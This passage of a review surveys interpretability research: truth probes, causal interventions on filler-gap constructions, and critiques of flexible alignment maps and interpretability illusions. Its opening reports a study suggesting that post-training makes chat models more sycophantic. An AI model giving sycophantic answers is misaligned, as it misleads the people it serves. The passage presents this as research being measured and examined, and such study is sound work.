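None of these held-out tests includes sycophantic lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides the closest evidence. It tested probes for other kinds of truth on sycophantic answers, both in base models, which only continue text, and in the chat models that post-training turns them into. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

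The researchers conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds, and suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The conclusion has some support, but in the Qwen models the difference appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly. If each model supplied its own sycophantic answers, the base and chat models were also tested on different examples. The suggested explanation is speculative, because post-training changes much more than this geometry.

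### Erasing one kind of truth

To show that general and specific directions coexist, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and so on. This produced five general directions at right angles to one another. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After also deleting directions that only some domains shared, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were near chance in the rest.

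Finding five general directions doesn't rule out that each is just a sum of domain-specific directions. If each domain had only one direction of its own, deleting their sum would leave no second direction that worked in every domain. But the researchers extracted four specific directions per domain, and these can be combined into several different sums.

They also used LEACE, which removes just enough from the activations that no linear probe can decode a chosen property. After they erased one kind of truth, new probes for the other kinds were still perfect in their own domains. They conclude that the domains have distinct directions. The result does show that the codes aren't identical, but they could still be very similar. When noise is low, a small difference between codes is enough for a new probe to work after erasure, just as a small overlap is enough for transfer. Suppose two codes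 have a cosine of 0.9 and the noise is again 0.2. Deleting the first direction leaves 0.44 of a unit of the second, which is enough for more than 98% accuracy.

The transfer scores after erasure are more informative. The new probes still worked in some other domains and failed completely in others, depending on which kind of truth was missing. A model fitted to these scores assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to a fully general direction or fully specific ones. Eight domains can form 255 groups, so other allocations might fit nearly as well. Still, partly shared directions would explain why transfer is good within some groups of tasks and poor between them.

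### Steering with general and specific directions

If later layers used a general truth direction, adding it to the activations should make a model more truthful. The researchers tested this on Llama 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the right answer. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07.

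These effects are tiny. Assuming natural logarithms, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. The effects were larger when the right answer was already more likely and close to zero when the wrong answer was, so steering hardly ever corrected a mistake. The specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

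The paper offers two explanations. The first is that the test contained only factual questions, which suits directions derived from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction is only a sum, and the model's output depends on the specific directions within it. But a sum that included the useful factual directions should still have helped a little, unless the sycophantic part outweighed them, so the second explanation probably depends on the first.

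A test on one type of question can't show whether a direction is generally useful. The researchers would need to steer with each direction in every domain, including on questions where an expert pushes the wrong answer, and compare the effects with those of random directions. Cho and colleagues included random directions when they steered Qwen2-7B. Moving from one extreme to the other along their correctness direction reduced errors on TruthfulQA from 61% to 52%, while a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point. But their direction also came from TruthfulQA, and they note that nobody has tested its effect on other datasets, so it remains an open question whether the model uses the same direction across domains.

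### Removing cues in the answers

If correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones in the training data, a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness, and then fail on a dataset without that pattern. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed labels to prevent this. They had three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answer questions from TriviaQA, and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Any answer, correct or wrong, could come with either word, so neither the length of the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

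They then tested these probes, without retraining, on questions from HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Small neural-network probes reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. In five of six cases, they beat similar probes trained in the usual way to label answers as correct or incorrect. The usual probes had done better on TriviaQA in two of the three models, which would be expected if those probes relied on cues specific to that dataset.

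Transfer to HaluEval worked for Bhandari and colleagues but failed badly for Cho and colleagues. The two studies used different training data, but the difference in results is probably due mostly to the source of the answers. Bhandari and colleagues took only the questions from HaluEval and let the models write their own answers, which avoids whatever makes the supplied wrong answers so easy to spot.

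Balanced labels don't stop a neural network from combining cues. It could learn that "True" fits a short answer and "False" a long one, and so rely on length again, a risk Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe can't combine cues this way by itself, which makes their linear results more convincing. Their best type of linear probe on TriviaQA scored 0.56 to 0.70 on the new datasets and beat the usual neural-network probes in five of six cases, though by only one or two points on PopQA.

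The two methods also read activations at different positions, the new probes at the added word and the usual ones at the end of the answer. The word "True" or "False" may prompt the model to evaluate its answer, which could improve transfer regardless of the labels. Training the usual kind of probe at the added word would separate the effect of position from the effect of the labels.

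## Questions, relative clauses and clefts: a causal alignment that transfers

Steering experiments have not settled whether a model uses the same truth direction in every domain. Researchers have run a more direct test for grammar, in which they learn a direction from its effect on the model's output in one context, then check whether it has the same effect in another. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this for sentences whose object is missing from its usual place.

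In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate", although English normally puts the object after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. The cleft sentence "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" has the same gap, but its filler is "the gazelle". In both sentences, a reader or a model has to keep track of the filler until the gap, which may come many words later.

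Many linguistic theories hold that questions, relative clauses and clefts share an abstract mechanism. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) cite evidence that adults process several of these constructions in similar ways. But questions and clefts have their own peculiarities, so a learner could handle them separately. Earlier studies of language models mostly examined predictions rather than activations, with mixed results.

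### Learning a direction from its effect

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The one-dimensional version of DAS uses a single direction as its subspace. The method needs pairs of sentences, a source and a base, that differ in one respect. The source might be "I know who the man liked", which should end there with a full stop, and the base might be "I know that the man liked", which still needs an object such as "him".

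1. Run the model on both sentences and record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the word "the". Call them s for the source and b for the base.
2. Take a direction a of length one, random at first, and replace b with b + (s·a − b·a)a.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how probable the source's continuation, the full stop, has become.
4. Adjust a by gradient descent to make that continuation more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

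Only a changes during training, while all the model's own weights stay fixed. Each combination of layer and position gets its own direction.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with b = (2, 1), s = (1, 8) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 2 and s·a = 7, so the source is 5 units further along a. The new activation is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). It matches the source along a, since (5, 5)·a = 7, and it matches the base in the direction perpendicular to a.

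To measure the effect, Boguraev and colleagues used a log odds-ratio from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*:

odds score = log [ P(base word) / P(source word) before × P(source word) / P(base word) after ]

If "him" is four times as probable as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop is four times as probable as "him" afterwards, the score is log 16, or about 2.8 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. A positive score doesn't guarantee that the swap changes which token is more probable. If "him" had started 100 times as probable as the full stop, the same score would still leave it about six times as probable.

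To test transfer, the researchers kept a direction fixed and applied it to a different construction. By their description, both sentences in a test pair come from the new construction, so the test transfers only the direction, not the value along it. This helps because any uniform shift between questions and clefts cancels out in s·a − b·a. Their introductory diagram suggests a stricter test that inserts the value from a question into a cleft.

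### Seven constructions and two controls

| Construction | With a filler | Next | Without a filler | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
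| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

Each construction also had a version about things instead of people (such as "I know what the man built") and versions with a second clause ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked").

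The first control was subject-verb agreement. "The boy that the man liked" continues with "is" and "The boys that the man liked" with "are", so the model has to carry information over a similar distance, but about the subject's number rather than the presence of a filler. The second control required the same output tokens but had no filler. A sentence can end after "ran" but needs an object such as "him" after "liked".

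The researchers trained directions either on a single construction or on all the constructions except one. The second design avoids the main weakness of joint truth probes, because the test construction isn't in the training data. They found similar patterns in three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. But the Pythia models all learned from the same data in the same order, so this is weaker replication than three unrelated models would provide.

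### Transfer is nearly complete at the verb

In the single-clause sentences, directions affected the filler-gap constructions significantly more than either control at every position, even when Boguraev and colleagues had left the test construction out of training. The table gives the average odds scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calculated from their regression coefficients. "Animacy" is whether the filler is a person or a thing.

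| Position | In training, same animacy | Left out, same animacy | In training, other animacy | Left out, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Noun | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Verb | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Leaving a construction out of training reduces the effect by less than one point at the verb, where transfer is therefore about 94% complete, but halves the effect at the filler.

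Boguraev and colleagues compare the influence of animacy with the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if some of its words recur. Animacy itself may not be the cause, because changing it also changes "who" to "what" and, in most of the constructions, the expected object from "him" to "it". The example sentences also use different verbs. At the verb, changing animacy produces a drop of about four and a half points even within the same constructions, several times the drop from moving to a new construction. The direction learned at the verb seems to depend a good deal on particular words.

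Shared words may also explain some of the transfer at the filler. Five of the seven constructions mark the filler with a word like "who" or "what", so a direction that detects those words would transfer among those five without representing anything more abstract. Transfer at the filler was about 1.5 points higher when two constructions had the same kind of filler. Clefts and topicalization are better tests at this position because their fillers are ordinary noun phrases.

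### Sources, sinks and frequency

Some constructions were mainly sources, meaning that their directions worked well on other constructions. Others were mainly sinks, meaning that directions from other constructions worked well on them. Boguraev and colleagues compared these roles with how often each construction occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web. Relative clauses occurred 504 times, embedded questions 308, direct questions 82, clefts 20, and pseudo-clefts and topicalization 6 each. Rarer constructions tended to be stronger sinks, and more common ones had a weak tendency to be sources. The researchers suggest that a model encounters common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, and reuses those mechanisms to process rare ones.

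Two of the six frequency counts don't fit, because relative clauses are the most common construction but a weak source, and topicalization is rare but a weak sink. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions have in common with the others. In their regressions, similar constructions do transfer better to each other, but one of the features they use overlaps with the output. The three constructions embedded under a verb phrase (the two embedded questions and the cleft) are also ones that end in a full stop.

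Their normalization could also create sources and sinks. They divide each transfer score by the direction's score on its own training construction. Suppose constructions A and B share the same direction, but swaps along it score 4 in A and 8 in B because B's outputs are easier to change. A's direction then gets 8/4 = 2 when tested on B, while B's gets 4/8 = 0.5 when tested on A. A therefore looks like a source and B like a sink. Dividing instead by the score of a direction trained on the test construction would give 1 both ways, much as comparing probes with the test context's ceiling removes the asymmetry caused by unequal noise.

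Desai and Nair tested the frequency account on a smaller model trained on about 100 million words, an amount of language that a child might encounter by the age of 12. They expected directions to transfer better from questions, which are common, to topicalization, which children hardly ever hear. They found the opposite:

| | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
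| Trained on topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Transfer reaches 74% of the test construction's ceiling from topicalization to questions and 63% the other way, so unequal ceilings explain only part of the gap. Desai and Nair report that transfer became about equally strong both ways with more training. Their experiment supports a shared direction, because transfer was clear both ways, but it does not support the frequency explanation.

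### Across a clause boundary

Boguraev and colleagues also applied directions from single-clause sentences to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect was above chance up to "nurse", dropped at "said", recovered slowly over the next few words, and was clearly above chance again at "liked". The failure was therefore in the middle of the sentence, although they summarize it as a failure to generalize across clause boundaries.

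The early success does not test transfer, because the model reads from left to right and the single-clause and two-clause sentences are the same up to that point. The task changes at "said". At the verb in a single clause, the model would have to choose between a full stop and an object, whereas here it should predict "that". At "liked", the choice is again between a full stop and an object, and the direction works again. The single-clause direction therefore seems to be involved in filling the gap but not in carrying the filler past the first verb. The model must keep information about the filler somehow, since the final prediction depends on it, but may use other directions to do so.

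### What the intervention adds to a probe

Changing the activation along a direction learned from one construction changes the next word the model predicts in another. This is evidence that the model uses the same direction in both constructions, which probes alone can't establish.

The transfer is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Arora and colleagues had tested questions after "know" in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Averaged over layers, the DAS direction scored 10.5 and a probe's direction scored 3.6. Replacing the entire activation with the source input's activation scored only 3.7. Swapping along the DAS direction alone therefore had almost three times the effect of swapping the whole activation, which includes that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that when this happens, the network may not itself produce the effect being measured.

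*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen. Suppose the first of two numbers varies with the filler but no later layer uses it, while later layers use the second number but it is always zero. With b = (−1, 0) and s = (1, 0), a complete swap doesn't change the output. But a swap along a = (0.71, 0.71) produces about (0, 1), which changes the output because the second number is no longer zero. Such a direction would also transfer to any construction where the first number varies in the same way. Boguraev and colleagues intervened on the output of whole layers, where this kind of illusion may be less likely. A larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, but it does mean that the size of the effect is a poor measure of how much the model relies on that direction.

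A flexible search can inflate a score, especially with more powerful alignments. To measure this effect, Arora and colleagues trained new directions on the same sentence pairs but replaced the two expected words with "dog" and "give", which are unrelated to the grammar. On the questions after "know", DAS scored only 1.9 points above this control, and the probe's direction scored 2.5 points above it. Boguraev and colleagues didn't include such a control in their 2025 study.

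### How far the controls reach

A direction at the verb might only raise the probability of a full stop. The control with "ran" and "liked" is a reasonable test of this, because "ran" also leads to a full stop and "liked" to "him". If the direction set only the balance between those two outputs, "ran" and "liked" should differ along it, especially in the last layers. Transfer to this control was significantly lower, so the direction must be at least partly specific to fillers.

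However, this control can't show much at positions before the verb. Its sentences have different words there to match the layout of the others, but those words don't affect whether an object should follow, so a swap there should have little effect whatever the direction represents. The agreement control has a meaningful contrast early in the sentence ("boy" or "boys"), but its outputs are "is" and "are". Neither control tests whether an early direction would affect the choice between a full stop and "him" for some reason other than a filler.

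Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, filled part of this gap. For every direction, they trained a second one on the same sentence pairs, positions and output words but with the labels exchanged, and reported the difference in odds scores. They trained directions on simple questions such as "I saw what she got" and tested them on longer ones such as "I saw what she went back and got". Some of their test sentences sound fine, but others, such as "I know what she hates art and loves", sound wrong to most people.

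The directions worked better on sentences where the model more strongly predicted a gap. Boguraev and Mahowald measure this strength by comparing the model's predictions after "what" and after "that". Their measure is the same as the odds score for swapping the entire input, so the correlation means that the single direction has more effect where the filler itself has more effect. One would expect this if the model normally uses the direction, but all the test sentences share their filler word and outputs with the training sentences, so the test is narrower than a test of transfer from questions to clefts.

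A separate problem is that the 2025 study scores each position by its highest-scoring layer, which can exaggerate how much two constructions share. Suppose a direction scores 6 at layer 8 and 5 at layer 20 within its own construction, but 0 at layer 8 and 5 at layer 20 in a new one. The normalized transfer score is 5/6, or 83%, although nothing transfers at the layer where the effect was strongest. The controls are scored the same way, so taking the maximum can't easily explain why they score lower. The paper also plots the scores layer by layer, and those plots are a better basis for comparing sites.

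Normalized scores can also make a weak effect look as important as a strong one. The effects before the verb are real, but much smaller than the effect at the verb. Held-out constructions reach 65% of the training score at the noun and 49% at the filler, but both raw scores are only about 2, compared with 10.8 at the verb.

### One variable, possibly several mechanisms

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the model shares processing mechanisms across constructions. Their results are stronger evidence that the constructions share a variable, roughly "an object is missing", than that the same computation sets that variable in each construction.

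A model could recognize questions by the word "who" and clefts by the sequence "it was the boy that", using different components for each. Both sets of components could still write to the same direction, which later layers read at the verb. A swap at the verb would then transfer perfectly, because it replaces only the result of the computation. Researchers have to intervene earlier to detect a difference between the two computations, and the observed transfer is weakest there. Weak transfer at the filler doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since the model may not have finished identifying the construction by then, but it leaves that possibility open.

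Even interventions that work every time can mislead us about what a model has computed. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, as with "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved in every swap like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model had stored the two words together and had not yet computed how they were related. A single direction doesn't split this way, but a direction found at the filler could similarly represent the presence of "who" instead of a missing object.

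Researchers could test for a shared mechanism by identifying the components that write to the direction in questions, disabling them, and checking whether the model also stops predicting gaps in clefts. Boguraev and Mahowald took a step toward this by learning separate directions inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. The attention parts had strong effects just before the feed-forward parts did, which suggests that attention moves information about the filler and the feed-forward parts process it. Repeating that analysis on clefts and relative clauses would show whether the same parts play the same roles in those constructions.

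## Alignments that fit networks unable to do the task

Researchers use interventions partly because a decoder can succeed with information the network never uses. But a causal alignment also depends on a learned mapping, and a flexible enough mapping can produce the expected results even in a network with random weights. Neuroscientists found a simpler version of this problem with encoding models, which predict brain activity from features of a stimulus. When such a model predicts activity for new stimuli, researchers often conclude that the brain region represents those features.

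Popov, Ostarek and Tenison (2018), in *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations*, tested this inference on a code they understood completely. They wrote the numbers from 0 to 99,999 in binary and treated the 17 binary digits as voxels. They used linear regression to predict the binary digits from the five decimal digits, fitting it on 90% of the numbers and testing it on the rest. On average, the prediction was closer to the right number's binary code than to 70% of the codes in the test set. Guessing would give 50%.

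Binary codes contain no decimal digits, but the regression still works because each number has a fixed form in both systems, so one form partly predicts the other. For example, the first binary digit is 1 only for numbers from 65,536 up, so the first decimal digit almost determines it. The test numbers were all new, so even success on new examples didn't show that the features matched the code. However, Popov and colleagues found systematic errors in the predictions. They recommend comparing rival models and checking how accurate predictions are, not only whether they beat chance.

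### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much stronger result for causal alignments. Every alignment relies on a map that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates before the swap. DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of a causal alignment doesn't require this. The theorem allows any reversible map and makes five assumptions:

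- The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

If these conditions hold, for any algorithm that does the task, there is a map under which every swap changes the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicts.

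The earlier addition example shows how the proof works. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3, the source is 4 + 5 + 6, and the proposed variable is the sum of the first two numbers. The proof uses a map under which each coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, one coordinate identifies 4 + 5 + 6 and the rest identify 1 + 2 + 3. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can translate it back into any activation, including one that makes the network output 12. The map then does the addition, regardless of what the network computes. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

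### What flexible maps do in practice

The map in the proof is a kind of lookup table that nobody could learn from examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. So they also tested learnable maps, including rotations (their "linear" maps) and reversible neural networks (their "nonlinear" maps).

Their clearest experiment used small networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task involves three comparisons, A, B and C, and the answer is "(A and B) or (B and C)". This is logically the same as "B and (A or C)", but the intermediate steps differ. They trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the longer formula in its second layer and another to hold those of the shorter one. They then fitted alignments for both formulas to each network. These are the interchange intervention accuracies at that layer:

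| Network trained to use | Alignment fitted for | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer formula | Longer formula | about 100% | about 100% |
| Longer formula | Shorter formula | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Shorter formula | Shorter formula | about 100% | about 100% |
| Shorter formula | Longer formula | about 65% | about 100% |

With a linear map, a researcher could tell which formula each network used. With a nonlinear map, both formulas fit both networks.

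On a similar task with two possible answers, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% accuracy in a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that copies the first part of the input, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training swaps for this algorithm almost perfectly, but with 1.28 million, its accuracy was no better than 55% even on the swaps it was trained on.

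The team also tested language models on indirect object identification. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, for example, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with all four models when they still had random weights. The maps also aligned it with the trained versions of the two smallest models, though less well.

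The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training, even before that point, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned some of the task too.

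### New sentences and new names

These scores come from sentences outside the maps' training data, so memorized sentences can't explain them. But the training and test sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on different names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and the linear map worked fairly well. (The main text reports only that the map failed to generalize. The contrast between the two models is in an appendix.)

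The likely reason is that an untrained network gives each name an arbitrary set of activations. A flexible map can learn these one name at a time, along with the activations that make the network output each name, but this doesn't help with a name it wasn't trained on. If swaps succeed on new names, the network must process them the same way as the old ones, and the map can't have created that similarity. Transfer to new material is therefore good evidence that an alignment isn't just a product of fitting the map.

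How well a test detects a memorized alignment depends on how new its material is. The untrained model passed the test on new sentences but failed the test on new names, so a researcher who ran only the easier test would have mistaken a memorized alignment for a real one. Tests that reuse sentence templates or expected outputs from the data used to fit the map can mislead in the same way. The map can rely on word positions if the template stays the same, and it can reuse activations that push the network toward the expected outputs if those stay the same.

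Linear maps can also memorize words. The 410-million-parameter model has 1,024 activations per token. Before the model is trained, a linear probe at its input layer could therefore assign any labels to as many as 1,024 words and would then classify those words correctly in every new sentence.

The transfer from questions to clefts is an intermediate case, because the constructions differ but many of the sentences share their nouns, verbs and expected outputs.

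New material also has to include cases where rival explanations predict different outputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found an alignment for the final answer with an accuracy of about 78%. It worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, and there the answer is just C. A subspace that stored only C would score about 81% on random pairs of inputs, by my reckoning of the odds below, so 78% is no evidence that the subspace holds the answer. (The swap gives the predicted output whenever the source's C is true, which is half the time, and otherwise whenever "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which is 62.5% of the time.)

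### What makes an explanation good

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss the new theorem as a stronger version of this argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, and they largely accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if a map exists, because researchers can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, changing one variable without disturbing the others.

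An alignment's fit is not enough for a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do on untested inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. One explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who failed would have represented sameness of expression at best, rather than sameness in general.

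On this view, the reason to restrict maps is practical. A map that doesn't follow the network's own representations will probably fail on new inputs. Linear maps are a reasonable choice because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find alignments that helped predict whether a model would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

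The result with new names fits this account well. However, Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps in the theorem were strikingly hard to find in experiments. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first part of the input, but nonlinear maps easily fitted most of the other algorithms. Researchers therefore can't assume that bad maps will be too hard to learn. The account also leaves open how different the new inputs have to be.

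### Pathways that are normally dormant

An alignment can generalize perfectly and still be open to doubt, because a swap can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, as the two-number example in the previous section showed. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda give a version with a third unit, which carries the real signal. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x.

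With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The two swaps give the same output for every pair of inputs, so testing on new inputs can't distinguish them.

A similar result appeared in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

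| What they swapped at layer 8 | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All feed-forward activations | −8% |
| DAS direction in those activations | 47% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later layers can't read | 14% |
| The layer's full output | 124% |
| DAS direction in the full output | 141% |

The feed-forward part of the layer compresses 3,072 activations to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the DAS direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect, but should have made little difference if the direction represented a variable that the model uses. Swapping all the feed-forward activations didn't work at all. Makelov and colleagues regard the direction in the full output as genuine.

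Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the point for their three-unit network, where the distinction is artificial because rotating the coordinates turns the "illusory" direction into the ordinary one. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the boundaries between components matter. It has also narrowed, since Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

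### Linking two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem that doesn't require a dormant pathway. The team includes Boguraev and Mahowald, who ran the experiments on questions and clefts. The team invented a rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "the woman" would be followed by "are". English has no such rule, but they looked for a variable in Pythia-1B that follows it. A one-dimensional rotation had some effect on held-out sentences. A slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, had a strong effect.

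The map had linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to a direction that controls the verb. If the source and base differ by 2 along the gender direction and not at all along the verb direction, a swap along any single direction between the two can move the activation at most 1 unit along the verb direction, half the original difference. A map that can stretch coordinates has no such limit, which helps explain why it did better. Rotations only reduce the problem, and *Parasite Features* proves that they can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

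Testing transfer to new material may not expose such a link. If the model represents the gender of new nouns along the same direction, and that direction still controls the verb, the swaps should also succeed on new nouns and templates. The same doubt applies to transfer between questions and clefts.

### Four checks

The simplest check is to use the most restricted plausible map and report how the score changes with more flexible ones. An alignment that appears only with a flexible map needs other evidence. Researchers who use this check could miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks have such representations, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

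Researchers should also run the same procedure on an untrained network, with the same amount of training data. A high score means the map can do the task on its own. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because an untrained network lacks both the algorithm and ordinary features such as gender and number, which leaves the map fewer directions to link. A model that has learned language but can't do the task is a harder baseline, and so is a made-up rule like the one about gender and verbs.

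In the test on disjoint material, it helps to change the names, other content words, template and expected outputs one at a time, so that a drop in the score shows which of them the alignment depended on.

The last check compares the learned subspace with random subspaces of the same size. For swaps, this check is often too easy to pass, because a small random subspace contains almost none of the difference between two inputs.

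Deleting the subspace is more informative. *Parasite Features* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The more flexible map had found a subspace that seemed to control whether the model carries a one. Deleting it reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when ten random subspaces were deleted instead. That difference is about two and a half times the spread among the random results, so the subspace may contribute a little. But about 45% of random two-digit sums require carrying from the ones digit, so a model that depended on this subspace should have made many more mistakes, unless other components compensated for the deletion.

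## Portraits, beliefs and the past: one control subspace tested across contexts

Suppose a language model reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." To answer questions about the cup, it has to keep the two colors apart. It faces the same problem when the cup is green in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical. Formal semantics treats these cases separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued instead that they all involve one operation, which opens a "mental space" where things can have different properties.

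In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) conclude that language models work much as Fauconnier described. They learned a subspace that controls a model's answer in one kind of context and found that it also controls the answer in others. The transfer is well above their random baseline, but a subspace that only carries a color from one text to another could also produce it.

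### Vectors that hold pairs together

Earlier work had found transfer for a related skill. If a model is told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, it has to keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching vectors to the activations for each person and the corresponding country. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the vectors on the two countries, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, and swapping the vectors on the names as well restored it to at least 97%.

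The transfer test used texts with three pairs and replaced the differences between the pairs' vectors with differences measured on another task. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All the names first, then all the countries | 87% |
| Fruits | 80% |
| Colored shapes | 71% |
| Biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

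These vectors are averages over many texts from a different task, so they can't contain the right answer. But the transfer was weak for biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task that uses a different mechanism.

### From one kind of context to another

Steele and colleagues used nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, movies, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. Each text gives an object one of four colors in reality and another in the alternative context, in random order, and then mentions the object again ("Consider the cup"). In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at this last mention recovered the real color with 96% accuracy and the alternative color with 94%.

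They then used DAS to find a subspace at the last mention. The source text for each swap contained only one context, and a swap succeeded if it made the model answer with the alternative color. In Qwen, swapping a subspace of four directions succeeded every time. Swapping a single learned direction succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 58% for both a random direction and the direction between the two contexts' average activations.

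To test transfer, they applied a subspace trained on one kind of context to the others without changing it. Their transfer index compares its success rate with a floor and a ceiling:

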